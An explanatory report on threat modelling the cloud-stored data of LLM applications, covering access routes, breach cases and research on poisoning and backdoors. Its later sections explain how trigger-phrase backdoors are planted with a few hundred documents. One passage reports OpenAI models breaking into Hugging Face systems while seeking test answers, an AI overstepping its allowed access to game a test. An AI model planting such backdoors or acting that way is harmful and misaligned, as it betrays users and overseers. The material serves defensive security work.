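# Threat modelling LLM applications: poisoning, tampering and disclosure of data in cloud storage

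## What data does an LLM application keep in the cloud, and what is threat modelling?

An LLM application is software built around a large language model (LLM), a program trained on a very large amount of text to generate text of its own. Examples include customer-service chatbots, coding assistants and tools that answer staff questions from a company's own files. Besides the model, the application depends on stored data: the examples that developers used to train or adjust the model, the documents it looks up before answering, the written instructions that accompany each question, and the records of past conversations. Organisations commonly keep all of this in storage rented from a cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft or Google.

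Threat modelling means examining a system on paper to find out what could go wrong, ideally before the system is finished. In an LLM application, the stored data needs this examination as much as the model does. The US National Security Agency's *AI Data Security* (2025), written with five partner agencies from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and Britain, explains that a machine-learning model derives its decision rules from data, so whoever controls the data has some control over the rules.

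### The stores, from collection to chat log

A retailer, for example, might build an assistant to answer customers' questions about orders and returns. Its developers would first collect old support tickets, product pages and perhaps a dataset that a third party compiled from the web, and copy them into a store of raw data. A cleaning job would then remove duplicates and personal details and write the result to the training corpus. Developers use this stored data either to pretrain a model (teach it language from scratch) or to fine-tune one (adjust an existing model with a smaller set of examples). If the retailer trained a model at all, it would almost certainly fine-tune one.

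The training job reads the corpus and writes model files and checkpoints, which are copies of the partly trained model. Microsoft lists model files and checkpoints among the usual contents of its cloud storage. On Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for building on existing models, the job needs permission to list and fetch the training files and to write to the output location. AWS's *Troubleshooting model customization issues* tells customers to check for these permissions when a job fails.

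Once the assistant is running, it uses a different body of data, the application content. Fine-tuning is an awkward way to teach a model facts that change often, such as a returns policy, so many applications use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which fetches stored documents when a question arrives and gives them to the model as context. The retailer's staff put policies and manuals in a store of reference documents. An indexing job splits each document into passages, converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and saves the lists in a vector index. When a customer asks a question, the application converts it in the same way, finds the passages whose numbers are closest, and adds them to the prompt. AWS's *Amazon S3*, a page on connecting document storage to Bedrock, describes an incremental sync that updates this system when files are added, changed or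 deleted. An edit to one stored file can therefore reach customers after the next sync, without any change to the model or the application's code.

The prompt also contains a template, the developers' standing instructions for the assistant. Some applications act as agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with some independence and also keep a memory. AWS's *Security considerations for data in generative AI* describes individual and shared agent memories that hold context, past actions and intermediate results.

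After answering, the application writes the exchange to a chat log and stores any rating the customer gives. Developers may later pick examples from those records for further fine-tuning, in which case a customer with no account on the retailer's cloud storage indirectly contributes to the training data. For that reason, NSA wants organisations to handle user feedback to the same security standards as training data.

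| Store | Who normally writes to it | Who normally reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Raw collected data | Collection programs, data engineers, outside suppliers | Cleaning jobs, data engineers |
| Training corpus | Cleaning jobs, labellers, data engineers | Training jobs |
| Model files and checkpoints | Training jobs | Servers that run the model, testers |
| Reference documents | Staff responsible for each document | The indexing job, staff, sometimes the public |
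| Vector index | The indexing job | The running application |
| Prompt templates | Developers, when they release a new version | The running application |
| Agent memory | The running application | The running application |
| Chat logs and feedback | The running application, with text from users | Support staff, analysts, developers |

### Object storage and its access rules

Most of these stores can sit in object storage, which keeps files as "objects" in named containers. The best-known services are Amazon S3, Azure Blob Storage and Google Cloud Storage. Amazon and Google call the container a bucket, while Azure just calls it a container. AWS's *What is Amazon S3?* defines an object as a file and its metadata, such as the date it was last changed. Each object has a name that is unique within its bucket, and the bucket and object names form part of a web address. Access rules are the main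 barrier between the object and the rest of the internet. New S3 buckets are private, and a setting that blocks public access is on by default. S3 also offers vector buckets, so a vector index can be stored in the same service as the documents it indexes.

Access rules refer to identities, which are people or programs that the provider can recognise. A role is a set of permissions that a person or program takes on temporarily. The retailer's indexing job would have its own role; AWS's *Create a service role for Amazon Bedrock Knowledge Bases* (2026) lists access to the document source and the vector database among the permissions such a role needs. Administrators set out permissions in access policies, which they can attach to an identity or to the bucket itself. A bucket policy allows or refuses a request based on who makes it, the action requested, the objects involved, and conditions such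 as the requester's network address. The principle of least privilege is to give each identity only the access its task needs.

The word "key" has several unrelated uses in this field. In S3's documentation, an object's key is its name. An access key, called an account key in Azure, is a secret that a program presents to gain access to storage. Microsoft rates a leaked account key as a particularly high risk when it carries full rights to read, write and delete. *Delegate access by using a shared access signature* advises customers to have their programs sign in through Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service, wherever they can. An encryption key scrambles and unscrambles the data, and a program may need permission to use it as well as permission to read the bucket.

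A program can give an outsider with no identity in the system access to a single file by issuing a signed access link, a web address carrying a token that grants access for a set time. AWS's *Download and upload objects with presigned URLs* describes these links as bearer tokens, which means that anyone who holds one can use it repeatedly until it expires. AWS's links last at most seven days, and each covers one kind of operation on one named object. An upload link can also overwrite a file, because S3 replaces any existing object of the same name. Azure's version, the shared access signature (SAS), can be far broader. One type, the account SAS, can cover several storage services at once.

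The cloud provider and the customer share the work of securing all this. AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model* makes Amazon responsible for security "of" the cloud and the customer responsible for security "in" the cloud. For S3, Amazon runs the hardware, the operating system and the storage platform. According to AWS's *Amazon S3 security*, the customer manages the data and its encryption, classifies it, grants access to it, and switches on the tools that detect misuse. If the retailer's administrator makes the chat-log bucket public by mistake, the retailer is responsible, because S3 has worked as designed.

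### Threat modelling in four questions

In *Threat Modeling*, Adam Shostack (2017), a security consultant who spent nearly a decade at Microsoft, treats threat modelling as a skill most people already have. For example, he says a friend could start listing a house's weak points without having visited it, because houses have doors, locks and windows. He uses four questions to make the exercise orderly.

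Threat modelling starts with the question "What are we working on?" In *Understanding the Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, Shostack (2024) objects to the common rewording "What are we building?" because it draws a team into reopening finished parts of the system that are expensive to change. Teams usually answer the question with a data flow diagram. Microsoft's *Data-flow diagram elements* lists five components: processes, data stores, external entities such as users, the data flows between them, and trust boundaries. A trust boundary, conventionally drawn as a dashed or dotted line, marks a point where data passes between parts of a system that deserve different degrees of trust. On the retailer's diagram, one obviously runs between the customers and the application. Another runs between the chat logs and the training corpus, because people outside the company wrote much of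 the text in the logs. This boundary is easy to leave out, since the retailer owns both stores and may even keep them in the same bucket.

Once the team has the diagram, it asks "What can go wrong?" and may use a checklist to help. The best known is STRIDE, which Kohnfelder and Garg drew up for Microsoft's development teams in *The threats to our products* (1999). For each store and each flow, the team considers six types of threat. As Shostack sets out, each type damages a property that the system should have. The examples here come from the retailer's case.

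| Threat | Property at stake | Example in the retailer's storage |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | An outsider signs in with an engineer's stolen access key |
| Tampering | Integrity | Someone rewrites the returns policy in the reference documents |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | An employee deletes training files, and no log ties the deletion to that person |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | A stranger downloads the chat logs |
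| Denial of service | Availability | Someone overloads the vector index, and the assistant stops answering |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | A program with permission to read gives itself permission to write |

A real intrusion usually involves more than one row of the table. Kohnfelder and Garg note that elevation of privilege can enable tampering and that spoofing can give access to private data. They also distinguish three terms that people often use interchangeably. A threat is something undesirable that could happen, a vulnerability is the flaw that makes it possible, and an attack is what an intruder does to exploit the flaw. For example, the possible corruption of the retailer's training corpus is a threat, and a policy that lets every employee write to that corpus is a vulnerability.

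To keep the resulting list precise, teams can write each entry as a threat statement. AWS's *Threat modeling your generative AI workload to evaluate security risk* prescribes a fixed order: a threat source, with certain prerequisites, can take an action, which leads to an impact that harms named assets. For the retailer, one statement might run:

A contractor with write permission on the reference documents can compromise their integrity by replacing the returns policy with a false one. The assistant then promises refunds that the retailer does not owe.

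From the prerequisite, the defender can see that removing the contractor's write permission would block this particular route. A complete threat model contains many such statements, together with the diagrams and the chosen countermeasures.

Shostack lists four answers to the question "What are we going to do about it?" A team can mitigate a risk, eliminate it (for instance, by no longer collecting some data), accept it, or transfer it to someone else. AWS recommends that each threat ideally have at least one control to prevent it and one to detect it. Shostack, a consultant, estimates from experience that organisations find 80–90% of the issues reasonably straightforward to fix, but this may not hold for LLM applications.

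The closing question has two versions. Shostack asks "Did we do a good job?", while AWS follows the *Threat Modeling Manifesto*, a statement by a group of practitioners, in asking whether the job was good enough. Shostack accepts that the softer wording suits beginners but thinks it draws attention away from the long-term view. AWS's answer includes testing whether the countermeasures work and reopening the threat model whenever a new feature significantly changes the data flows, such as when a retailer starts to fine-tune on customer feedback.

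### Tampering, poisoning and disclosure

Of the six STRIDE threat types, tampering and information disclosure apply most directly to stored data. Tampering is any unauthorised change to the data, including deletion. The categories overlap somewhat, because deletion also damages availability, and AWS lists its example of deleted patient records under availability.

Training data poisoning means placing or altering training data so that the resulting model behaves as the attacker wants. An intruder can tamper with the corpus after the organisation has stored it, but poisoning can also happen without an unauthorised change to any store. NSA distinguishes data that is already compromised on ingestion from data that someone compromises afterwards. Its example of the first is public datasets that are lists of web addresses, where some of the listed domains have expired. Anyone who buys an expired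 domain controls what later users of the list download from it, and in many cases roughly $1,000 buys enough domains to poison a dataset effectively. The retailer's own engineer then downloads the bad files and saves them to the corpus with valid permissions, so access rules on the bucket cannot stop the poisoning.

Either case counts as poisoning because the harm passes through training. It appears only after the next training run, and correcting the file afterwards doesn't change the trained model. Some authors use the word more broadly, and AWS includes malicious content in a RAG system's documents. The narrower usage is practical because it separates poisoned training data from a false reference document, which stops causing harm once someone corrects it and updates the index. Replacing a finished model file is also tampering but not poisoning, since no training happens in between.

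Information disclosure means that someone obtains data they were not authorised to read. An intruder can download objects from the store, or the model's output can reveal the data. Models sometimes retain passages of their training data closely enough to reproduce them, which researchers call memorisation. AWS acknowledges cases in which LLMs have revealed parts of their training sets. A RAG application can leak data more directly, by retrieving a document that the person asking has no right to see. In either kind of output leak, the person never accesses the bucket directly, so the storage logs contain only the application's ordinary reads. The risk of disclosure through output supports NSA's general advice to classify an AI system's output at the same level as its input data.

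### Why reading and writing need different protection

Disclosure damages confidentiality, and tampering damages integrity. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling* defines confidentiality as data being available only to the people intended to access it, and integrity as data changing only in appropriate ways, at the hands of appropriate people. A bucket can need strict protection for one property and much less for the other. The retailer's returns policy is already on its website, so it hardly matters who reads the stored copy, but the assistant would repeat a single false edit to customers. Disclosure is the greater worry for the chat logs, because the application adds customers' messages to them all day and one unauthorised reader can copy names, addresses and complaints. A training corpus made from support tickets needs strict protection for both confidentiality and integrity.

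Storage services let administrators grant read and write access separately. AWS's *Configure access to Amazon S3 buckets* shows that S3 has distinct permissions for fetching an object, listing a bucket and writing an object. The retailer can therefore let its training job read the corpus and write only to the output bucket, which fits the least-privilege role in AWS's *Providing secure access, usage, and implementation for generative AI model customization*. An intruder who hijacks that job could still copy the corpus or corrupt the resulting model, but could not use the job's role to alter the corpus for later runs.

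A safeguard against one threat may not help with the other. Encryption can keep people who lack the right to decrypt stored data from reading it, but the service will also encrypt a false document from an authorised writer. A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, can reveal that someone has altered the file but not that someone has copied it. The damage also differs. The retailer can restore an altered policy document if somebody notices the change and a good copy survives, but it cannot recall a chat log that a stranger has already downloaded.

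## How do unauthorised people gain access to these stores?

A cloud storage service checks each request against its access rules. Intruders usually get in by making requests that the rules allow, either because someone made the rules too broad or because the intruder is using another person's identity. The table lists the main routes. The permissions that come with each route determine whether an intruder can read data, write it or do both.

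| Route | How it works | Access it usually gives |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous access | A bucket accepts requests from anyone | Reading; writing only if the rules also let strangers upload |
| Leaked key | An outsider signs in with a secret that belongs to a person or program | Whatever the owner had, often both |
| Signed access link | An outsider uses a link that covers too much or lasts too long | Reading if its creator chose read-only, otherwise both |
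| Over-privileged service role | An intruder takes control of a program and uses its permissions | Often both, because many programs read one store and write to another |
| Compromised supplier | An intruder enters through an outside company or product | Whatever access the customer gave the supplier |
| Insider | An employee or contractor misuses their own permissions | Reading for most staff, both for those who prepare the data |

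### Open buckets and leaked keys

Some buckets are public on purpose, for example to serve images to a website. Others are public because an administrator chose the wrong setting or forgot to reverse a temporary one. In Microsoft's account of attacks on Azure Blob Storage, attackers begin by searching for public buckets. They try likely names, which language models can now help generate, or consult indexes that list tens of thousands of public containers. An obscure name is therefore weak protection. In Azure, the container behind a static website stays public even after an administrator turns off anonymous access for the whole storage account.

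A leaked key gives an outsider the permissions of the person or program it belongs to. Truffle Security, which makes software for finding leaked keys and passwords, searched for them in every public dataset on Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and training data. *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets* (Ayrey, 2026) reports that the scan covered 187 million files, or 7.6 million gigabytes. The team tested the keys and passwords it found and counted 221,303 different ones that still worked, in 6,003 datasets.

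That total includes logins for databases, email services and messaging, and the counts for cloud storage are much smaller. Among the AWS keys, 3,343 passed an identity check and 907 could list buckets, which let the team see that 8,676 buckets existed. In the largest accounts, the team confirmed that buckets holding 51.7 terabytes had settings that block public access, but these settings do not stop someone who presents a valid key. The scan also found 237 live Hugging Face tokens with write access, and 70 with administrative rights over an organisation's account. An outsider holding one of these tokens might be able to change a dataset that other people train on.

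Truffle's team deliberately left most of this untested. For storage, it looked only at bucket names, settings and total sizes, and did not list, download or modify any objects. A key that can list buckets cannot necessarily open or change what is in them, so it is unknown how many of the 907 keys could have read or overwritten training data. The 237 write tokens are better evidence that tampering was possible, since Truffle counted them by what they authorise, but nobody tried to edit a dataset with one.

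Most of the keys had leaked somewhere else first. Programs that collect text from code repositories, web pages and chat logs copied them into a dataset, and people who built new datasets from that one copied them again. Every live AWS, Google Cloud and Azure key that Ayrey could attribute belonged to someone other than the dataset's publisher. In one case, someone had pasted code containing a Brazilian lending company's AWS key into a chatbot. The conversation ended up in a public collection of chatbot conversations, and about 18 copies of it now exist. Another key, for a different service, appeared in 1,131 datasets. Deleting one copy leaves the key exposed in the others, so the owner has to cancel the key.

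The scan covers only public datasets. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep their training data private, and so would the retailer. A private corpus that includes text from the same public collections would probably contain many of the same keys, but the scan does not measure how many keys leak from a company's own buckets.

### A signed access link that lasted too long

*38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*, by the cloud security company Wiz, describes a link that exposed far more data than its creators intended. Wiz's researchers found the link in June 2023 on GitHub, a code-sharing site, where Microsoft's AI researchers had posted it so that others could download image-recognition models. It was an account SAS, the broad kind of Azure link, and it covered the entire storage account. Besides the models, the account held 38 terabytes of private data, including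 backups of two employees' computers.

The link's creators had given it "full control" instead of read-only access, so anyone who followed it could have overwritten or deleted files. The models were in a format that can run code when loaded, so an intruder could have planted malicious code in them to attack people who trusted Microsoft's download instructions. Wiz presents this as a possibility and reports no tampering. The Record's *Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of data from employee workstations* quotes a Microsoft spokesperson as saying that the incident exposed no customer data and put no other internal services at risk.

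Microsoft's researchers posted the link in July 2020, with an expiry date in October 2021. The day after it expired, someone extended the expiry date to October 2051. Microsoft cancelled the link two days after Wiz reported it, when it had been public for almost three years.

The way these links are created helps explain why a mistake can last so long. A user's own computer signs an account SAS with the storage account key, so Azure has no record that the link exists. The storage account looked private to anyone who inspected its settings. Logs can reveal that someone is using a link, but only if the customer has switched them on. To cancel a single account SAS, an administrator has to replace the key that signed it, which also breaks every other link signed with that key. Intruders can also exploit this weakness. Wiz cites a Microsoft report of attackers who issued themselves powerful links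 so they could get back into storage they had already compromised.

### Programs with more access than they need

An intruder who controls a program's code can use the permissions of the program's role without stealing a password, and those permissions can be as useful as a person's key.

Sysdig, another security company, observed an intrusion on 28 November 2025 that combined three of the routes in the table. *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes* (Brucato and Clark, 2026) reports that the intruder found working AWS credentials in public S3 buckets that held RAG data. The buckets had names typical of AI tools, which the intruder was searching for. The credentials belonged to an account that the victim had probably created to automate tasks on Bedrock. The account could read widely across the company's cloud services and change the code of small programs that ran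 there. The intruder replaced the code of one program that had an administrator's role, and used it to issue new keys for an administrator's account eight minutes after stealing the first credentials.

From there the intruder gained control of 19 identities and copied internal data from S3 buckets, along with stored secrets and logs. The intruder also saved scripts in the victim's buckets, so the access included writing, but Brucato and Clark report no change to the RAG data. The intruder seemed more interested in the victim's computing resources, and ran several commercial AI models and an expensive server at the victim's expense. Some of the intruder's code referred to an online repository that does not exist. Brucato and Clark take this and other signs to mean that a language model helped write the code.

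According to SC Media, AWS responded that the incident stemmed from misconfigured buckets, not from flaws in its infrastructure. The public buckets explain how the intruder got in, but not how a test account led to an administrator's powers, which Brucato and Clark attribute to the excessive permissions of the program's role. If the retailer had made the same two mistakes, closing the bucket would have stopped this intruder, but the next person to obtain the automation account's key could still have taken over everything.

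### Suppliers and insiders

Organisations often give outside suppliers legitimate access to their data. The retailer might hire a company to label support tickets, or use an outside service to test the assistant's answers. An intruder who compromises one of these suppliers can then use that access, even if the retailer's own settings are all correct.

Braintrust, which sells a platform for evaluating and monitoring AI applications, discovered such an intrusion on 4 May 2026. SecurityWeek's *AI Firm Braintrust Prompts API Key Rotation After Data Breach* reports that hackers accessed one of its AWS accounts and probably obtained the keys that its customers use to call AI models. At least one customer was affected, and three more reported suspicious spikes in their use of AI services. Braintrust advised all its customers to replace those keys as a precaution, according to a notice quoted in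 Security Affairs' *Braintrust security incident raises concerns over AI supply chain risks*.

Jaime Blasco, chief technology officer of Nudge Security, told SecurityWeek that every such tool a company adopts "becomes a credential warehouse". The Braintrust case supports this, but it is weaker evidence about stored training data, because a key for calling a model does not necessarily give access to the customer's buckets, and neither Braintrust nor its customers reported altered datasets.

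A supplier's software can create the same risk when it connects directly to storage. Microsoft gives the example of MOVEit Transfer, a file-transfer product that some organisations had linked to Blob Storage. In 2023 attackers exploited a previously unknown flaw in MOVEit, and Microsoft attributed the attacks to Lace Tempest, a group known for ransomware.

Insiders already have valid accounts but can use them in unauthorised ways. A data engineer who prepares the retailer's corpus needs to read and write it, and a support worker needs to read chat logs. Good evidence on how often employees deliberately poison or steal AI data is hard to find. The closest cases in Truffle's scan are accidents. Ayrey traced about 700 tokens to datasets that had copied them from elsewhere, and 63 to owners who had published their own tokens in their own datasets. One of these owners was an administrator for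 several organisations that publish pretraining data, and had left a write token in one organisation's dataset. Truffle also found corporate upload tokens in datasets from a data-labelling company and from researchers at two AI labs. These people were careless, and nothing suggests that they meant harm, but their mistakes show that someone with permission to change training data can give that permission to strangers without noticing.

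### From a foothold to control of the data

The first key or role that an intruder obtains may cover only a small part of a company's storage, but Microsoft's account of Blob Storage explains how the intruder could go further. Suppose the retailer used Azure and someone stole a cloud administrator's sign-in token. If the administrator's role allowed it, the intruder could ask Azure for the storage account's own keys. These keys can give full access to the data and bypass the rules attached to individual identities, so the retailer's division of permissions would no longer restrict the intruder.

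The intruder would then try to keep that access. Microsoft's examples include creating a long-lived signed link, assigning a powerful role to an identity that the intruder controls, and allowing anonymous users to read a container. Some of these changes would remain in effect even if the retailer reset the administrator's password. The intruder might also loosen the firewall or turn off logging, and then look through the containers, backup schedules and immutability settings to find out which data is valuable and how it is protected.

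At that point the intruder could copy, overwrite or delete the data. Copying can be hard to spot, because Azure's own tools can move data to another Azure customer's storage without sending it across the public internet. Writing can affect data outside the container that the intruder controls, because many companies have automated jobs that copy and transform files from one store to another. An intruder who changed the raw support tickets could alter the retailer's training corpus without permission to write to it.

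Microsoft describes nearly every step as something attackers "may" or "could" do, and has not observed all of them. It states as fact that attackers are looking for environments with large stores of data, and that they frequently misuse legitimate administration tools to keep their access. The MOVEit attacks also happened. Microsoft says attackers "may" poison data in Blob Storage, but gives no example.

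Microsoft describes one route as theoretical. An attacker could upload a file to a container where each new file triggers an automated program, then use that program to reach other systems if its authentication was weak. A similar attack has since happened at Hugging Face. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that in July an intruder used a malicious dataset to run code on a machine that processes uploads, then stole cloud credentials and reached a limited set of internal datasets. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public datasets or models. Fortune (2026) explains that the intruder was a group of OpenAI's models looking for answers to a test. The weakness was in how Hugging Face's software handled datasets, so the case does not confirm Microsoft's exact scenario, but it shows that permission to upload a file can be enough to start an intrusion.

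Attackers have carried out the later steps on Azure itself. Microsoft's *Storm-0501's evolving techniques lead to cloud-based ransomware* (2025) describes how a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0501 moved from the internal network of a large company with several subsidiaries into its cloud. According to SecurityWeek, the group used Azure's Owner role to steal storage account keys, exposed previously unreachable accounts to the internet, and copied the data out. It then began deleting data on a large scale, tried to remove the protections that prevented some deletions, and encrypted what it still could not delete.

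Storm-0501 therefore had the access needed to poison a training corpus. It used that access for extortion, which depends on the victim noticing the damage. Someone who wanted to change a model's behaviour would instead try to make small changes that nobody noticed. Ransomware reports may show how attackers obtain write access, but they are little evidence of how often anyone uses it for quiet tampering.

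### How common are these weaknesses?

Security companies publish most of the available figures, and Tenable has some of the most specific ones on training data. Tenable's *Popular AI Tools Used in Cloud Environments are Highly Vulnerable* (2025) reports that 14% of organisations using Amazon Bedrock have at least one AI training bucket without an explicit block on public access, and that 5% have a bucket with overly broad permissions. The underlying report uses a narrower base for the first figure, which AWSInsider's *Cloud AI Risk Report Highlights Amazon SageMaker Root Access Exposures* (2025) quotes as 14.3% of the organisations that had configured Bedrock training buckets. That base would exclude companies that only run an existing model on Bedrock.

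A bucket without the block stays private until someone adds a rule that opens it, so the share of organisations whose training data strangers could read may be much smaller than 14.3%. A separate Tenable report comes closer to measuring real exposure. CIO Dive reports that scans between October 2024 and March 2025 found sensitive data in nearly one in ten publicly accessible storage buckets, though that figure covers buckets of every kind, not just those for AI.

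Excessive permissions for programs look more common. According to Tenable's *Cloud AI Risk Report 2025*, 77% of organisations that had set up notebooks (workspaces for writing and running code) on Google's Vertex AI service had at least one that used an over-privileged default account. Tenable's *Cloud and AI Security Risk Report 2026* finds that 18% of organisations let AWS's AI services take on roles with seriously excessive permissions. In 53% of organisations, outsiders' accounts could obtain critical excessive permissions. These figures count organisations with at least one problem, so a company with thousands of roles is more likely to be counted than one with ten, even if it manages them better.

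The samples have limits too. Tenable's 2025 findings come from systems that its products scanned between December 2022 and November 2024, and it collected most of the data for the 2026 report between April and October 2025. Organisations that pay for security scanning may be more careful than average, or may have bought it because they knew they had problems. Tenable's 2025 announcement omits the number of organisations behind the percentages. It also omits the rate for ordinary buckets, so readers cannot tell whether companies protect training data any worse than their other files.

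Tenable has a commercial interest in the results, and its *Who's Afraid of AI Risk in Cloud Environments?* acknowledges that the research helps to develop the company's security product. In *Securing AI Workloads in AWS*, Nuth (2026), Tenable's head of product marketing for cloud, uses the 14% figure and the Sysdig intrusion to argue for a type of monitoring that Tenable sells. The article also quotes an IBM finding that 97% of AI-related breaches occurred at organisations without proper AI access controls, and concludes that "almost none" of the AI workloads in use have such controls. IBM's figure covers only organisations that suffered a breach, so it cannot support a conclusion about the others.

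Truffle, Wiz and Sysdig sell products that address the problems they describe, which is a reason to be more careful with their general claims than with their accounts of particular incidents. Microsoft confirmed the exposure that Wiz found, and AWS accepted that misconfigured buckets lay behind the Sysdig case. Truffle shared its findings with Hugging Face before publishing them.

A scan of settings also doesn't show how often intruders use the weaknesses it finds, and incident records are better evidence of that. In Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report*, misconfiguration was the way in for 29.4% of incidents in the first half of 2025 and 21% in the second half. Software vulnerabilities accounted for 44.5% in the second half, according to TechRadar's *The cloud threat landscape is rapidly shifting*. Google also sells cloud security, and its figures include intrusions that didn't reach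 AI data. The fall in misconfiguration's share could reflect the growth in software attacks. Even so, the retailer has reason to check more than its bucket settings, because an unpatched program with access to the corpus could be at least as likely a way in.

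## What can someone who can write to the training data do to the model?

An intruder who can write to the training corpus can change the model without having access to it. The next training job will read the altered files with its own valid permissions and use them to adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine what it writes.

### From altered files to altered behaviour

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, a program repeatedly takes a passage from the corpus and has the model estimate the probability of each token from the tokens before it. The program then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make the actual tokens more probable. A setting called the learning rate controls the size of the adjustment. Fine-tuning works the same way, on examples such as customers' questions paired with good answers.

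The training program never checks whether a passage is true or who put it there. One odd file usually has little lasting effect on a large model, but files that repeat the same pattern push the parameters the same way each time, and eventually the model reproduces the pattern.

An intruder who can write to the retailer's corpus of support tickets could cause general degradation by scrambling thousands of them, which would make the assistant worse at everything. Adding tickets in which staff accept returns after 90 days, when the real limit is 30, would plant a targeted falsehood. The intruder could also create a backdoor by adding tickets in which staff approve any refund if the customer's message contains a certain odd phrase, and otherwise follow the policy. The retailer's testers would probably notice the degradation, and they would find the falsehood if they asked about returns. Ordinary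 testing would find the backdoor only if somebody typed the phrase by chance.

### Degradation and planted preferences

For general degradation, the percentage of bad data matters. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, pretrained matched pairs of models, one on clean text and one on text with a known fraction corrupted. They compared the models' perplexity on clean text. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts what comes next, so a higher figure is worse. The relative increase in perplexity, Δ, roughly followed a power law:

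Δ ≈ C × ε^a

Here ε is the poisoned fraction, and C and a are constants for a given model size and stage of training. Adding clean data lowers ε and so reduces the damage.

The exponent a determines how fast the damage falls as the amount of poison shrinks. Halder and colleagues prove that if the training objective responds smoothly to the poison, a should generally be 2, so a tenth of the poison does a hundredth of the damage. The exponents they measured were not whole numbers. The researchers suggest that much of what a model learns comes from rare examples, which brings the exponent below 2 in their simplified model. Small amounts of poison would then do more harm than the smooth theory predicts. It is still a hypothesis that the same mechanism operates in real language models.

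Much smaller fractions can plant a preference. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, trained models on web text containing a small amount of invented questions and answers that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. On questions the models had not seen, they measured how often each model gave the higher probability to an answer favouring the chosen company. The largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, did so 52.5% of the time when trained on clean data. Poison amounting to 0.001% of the training tokens raised the figure to 63.7%, and a hundred times as much raised it only to 71.5%. These figures predate fine-tuning, which removed most of the effect.

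### Souly and colleagues' 250 documents

Researchers used to describe backdoor attacks on pretraining by the share of the corpus an attacker controlled. Zhang and colleagues, for example, poisoned 0.1% of the data in 2024. Larger models train on more text, so if an attack required a fixed share, an attacker would need far more poisoned text for a larger model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption.

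They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each received about 20 training tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently. To separate the effect of model size from that of data, the team also trained the two smaller models on half and on double that amount. The runs ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The training data for each run contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, scattered at random. The team trained each of the 24 combinations with three different seeds, for a total of 72 models.

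The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the phrase, then random tokens. To test the backdoor, the team gave each model 300 opening passages, with and without the phrase, and compared the perplexity of what it wrote next. Gibberish has high perplexity because it is hard to predict. An increase of 50 per token already meant the text was visibly damaged.

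With 100 poisoned documents, the attack failed. With 250, the increase exceeded 200 at all four model sizes, while the models still wrote coherent text when the phrase was absent. In Anthropic's charts, the 600-million-parameter model finished lowest, at about 240, and the three larger models finished at roughly 400 to 500. With 500 documents, results for the four sizes largely overlapped.

The 250 documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, or 420,000 tokens in total. The table shows their share of each corpus, and how many documents an attacker would have needed if the attack required the same share as in the standard run at the smallest size.

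| Model | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a constant 0.0035% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million, half the usual data | 6 billion | 0.007% | 125 |
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 830 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 2,900 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 5,400 |

At the earlier benchmark of 0.1%, poisoning the largest model would have taken about 155,000 documents of this length. In these experiments, diluting the poisoned documents in a bigger corpus gave almost no protection, although a defender who thought in percentages would expect it to. A bigger corpus also tends to draw on more sources, which gives an attacker more places to insert the same 250 documents.

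This may be partly because the trigger phrase rarely appears in clean text, so clean text does little to correct what the model has learned about it. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset the extra clean data.

The team checked the result with a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. They resumed training Pythia, an open research model with 6.9 billion parameters, from an intermediate stage and varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. Poisoning was somewhat less efficient when many poisoned examples fell into one batch, the group of examples processed before each parameter update. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour.

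### Fine-tuning takes fewer examples

The retailer would fine-tune a model, so this part of the study is closer to its case. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a mixture of harmless examples, refusals of harmful requests, and poisoned examples in which a trigger phrase preceded a harmful answer. The model still refused most harmful requests without the phrase but complied when it was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

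They found the same pattern with GPT-3.5-turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. For the switch to German, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Poisoned examples made up 5–9% of the smallest dataset and less than 0.1% of the largest. According to the equation they fitted to these results, a dataset a hundred times larger needs only about five more poisoned examples, but they warn that other equations could also fit the data.

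Training settings had more influence than the amount of clean data. At a high learning rate, 20 poisoned examples were enough to pass 80%, but at a sixteenth of that rate it took 90. In the Llama experiments, poison worked best when spread evenly through the dataset and mostly failed when placed at the beginning, because the clean examples that followed gradually removed the backdoor.

If the retailer's corpus held 20,000 tickets, 90 poisoned ones would make up 0.45% of it. An employee who read 100 tickets at random would more likely than not see none of them.

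### Exceptions to the fixed count

The success of some poisoning attacks depends on the percentage of training examples that are poisoned, rather than on a fixed count. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) hid a preference for a person, country or religion in ordinary-looking fine-tuning answers. The attack worked as well with 2,000 poisoned examples in a set of 5,000 as with 4,000 in a set of 10,000. None of the dataset filters they tested reliably stopped it, though audits of the finished model sometimes detected it.

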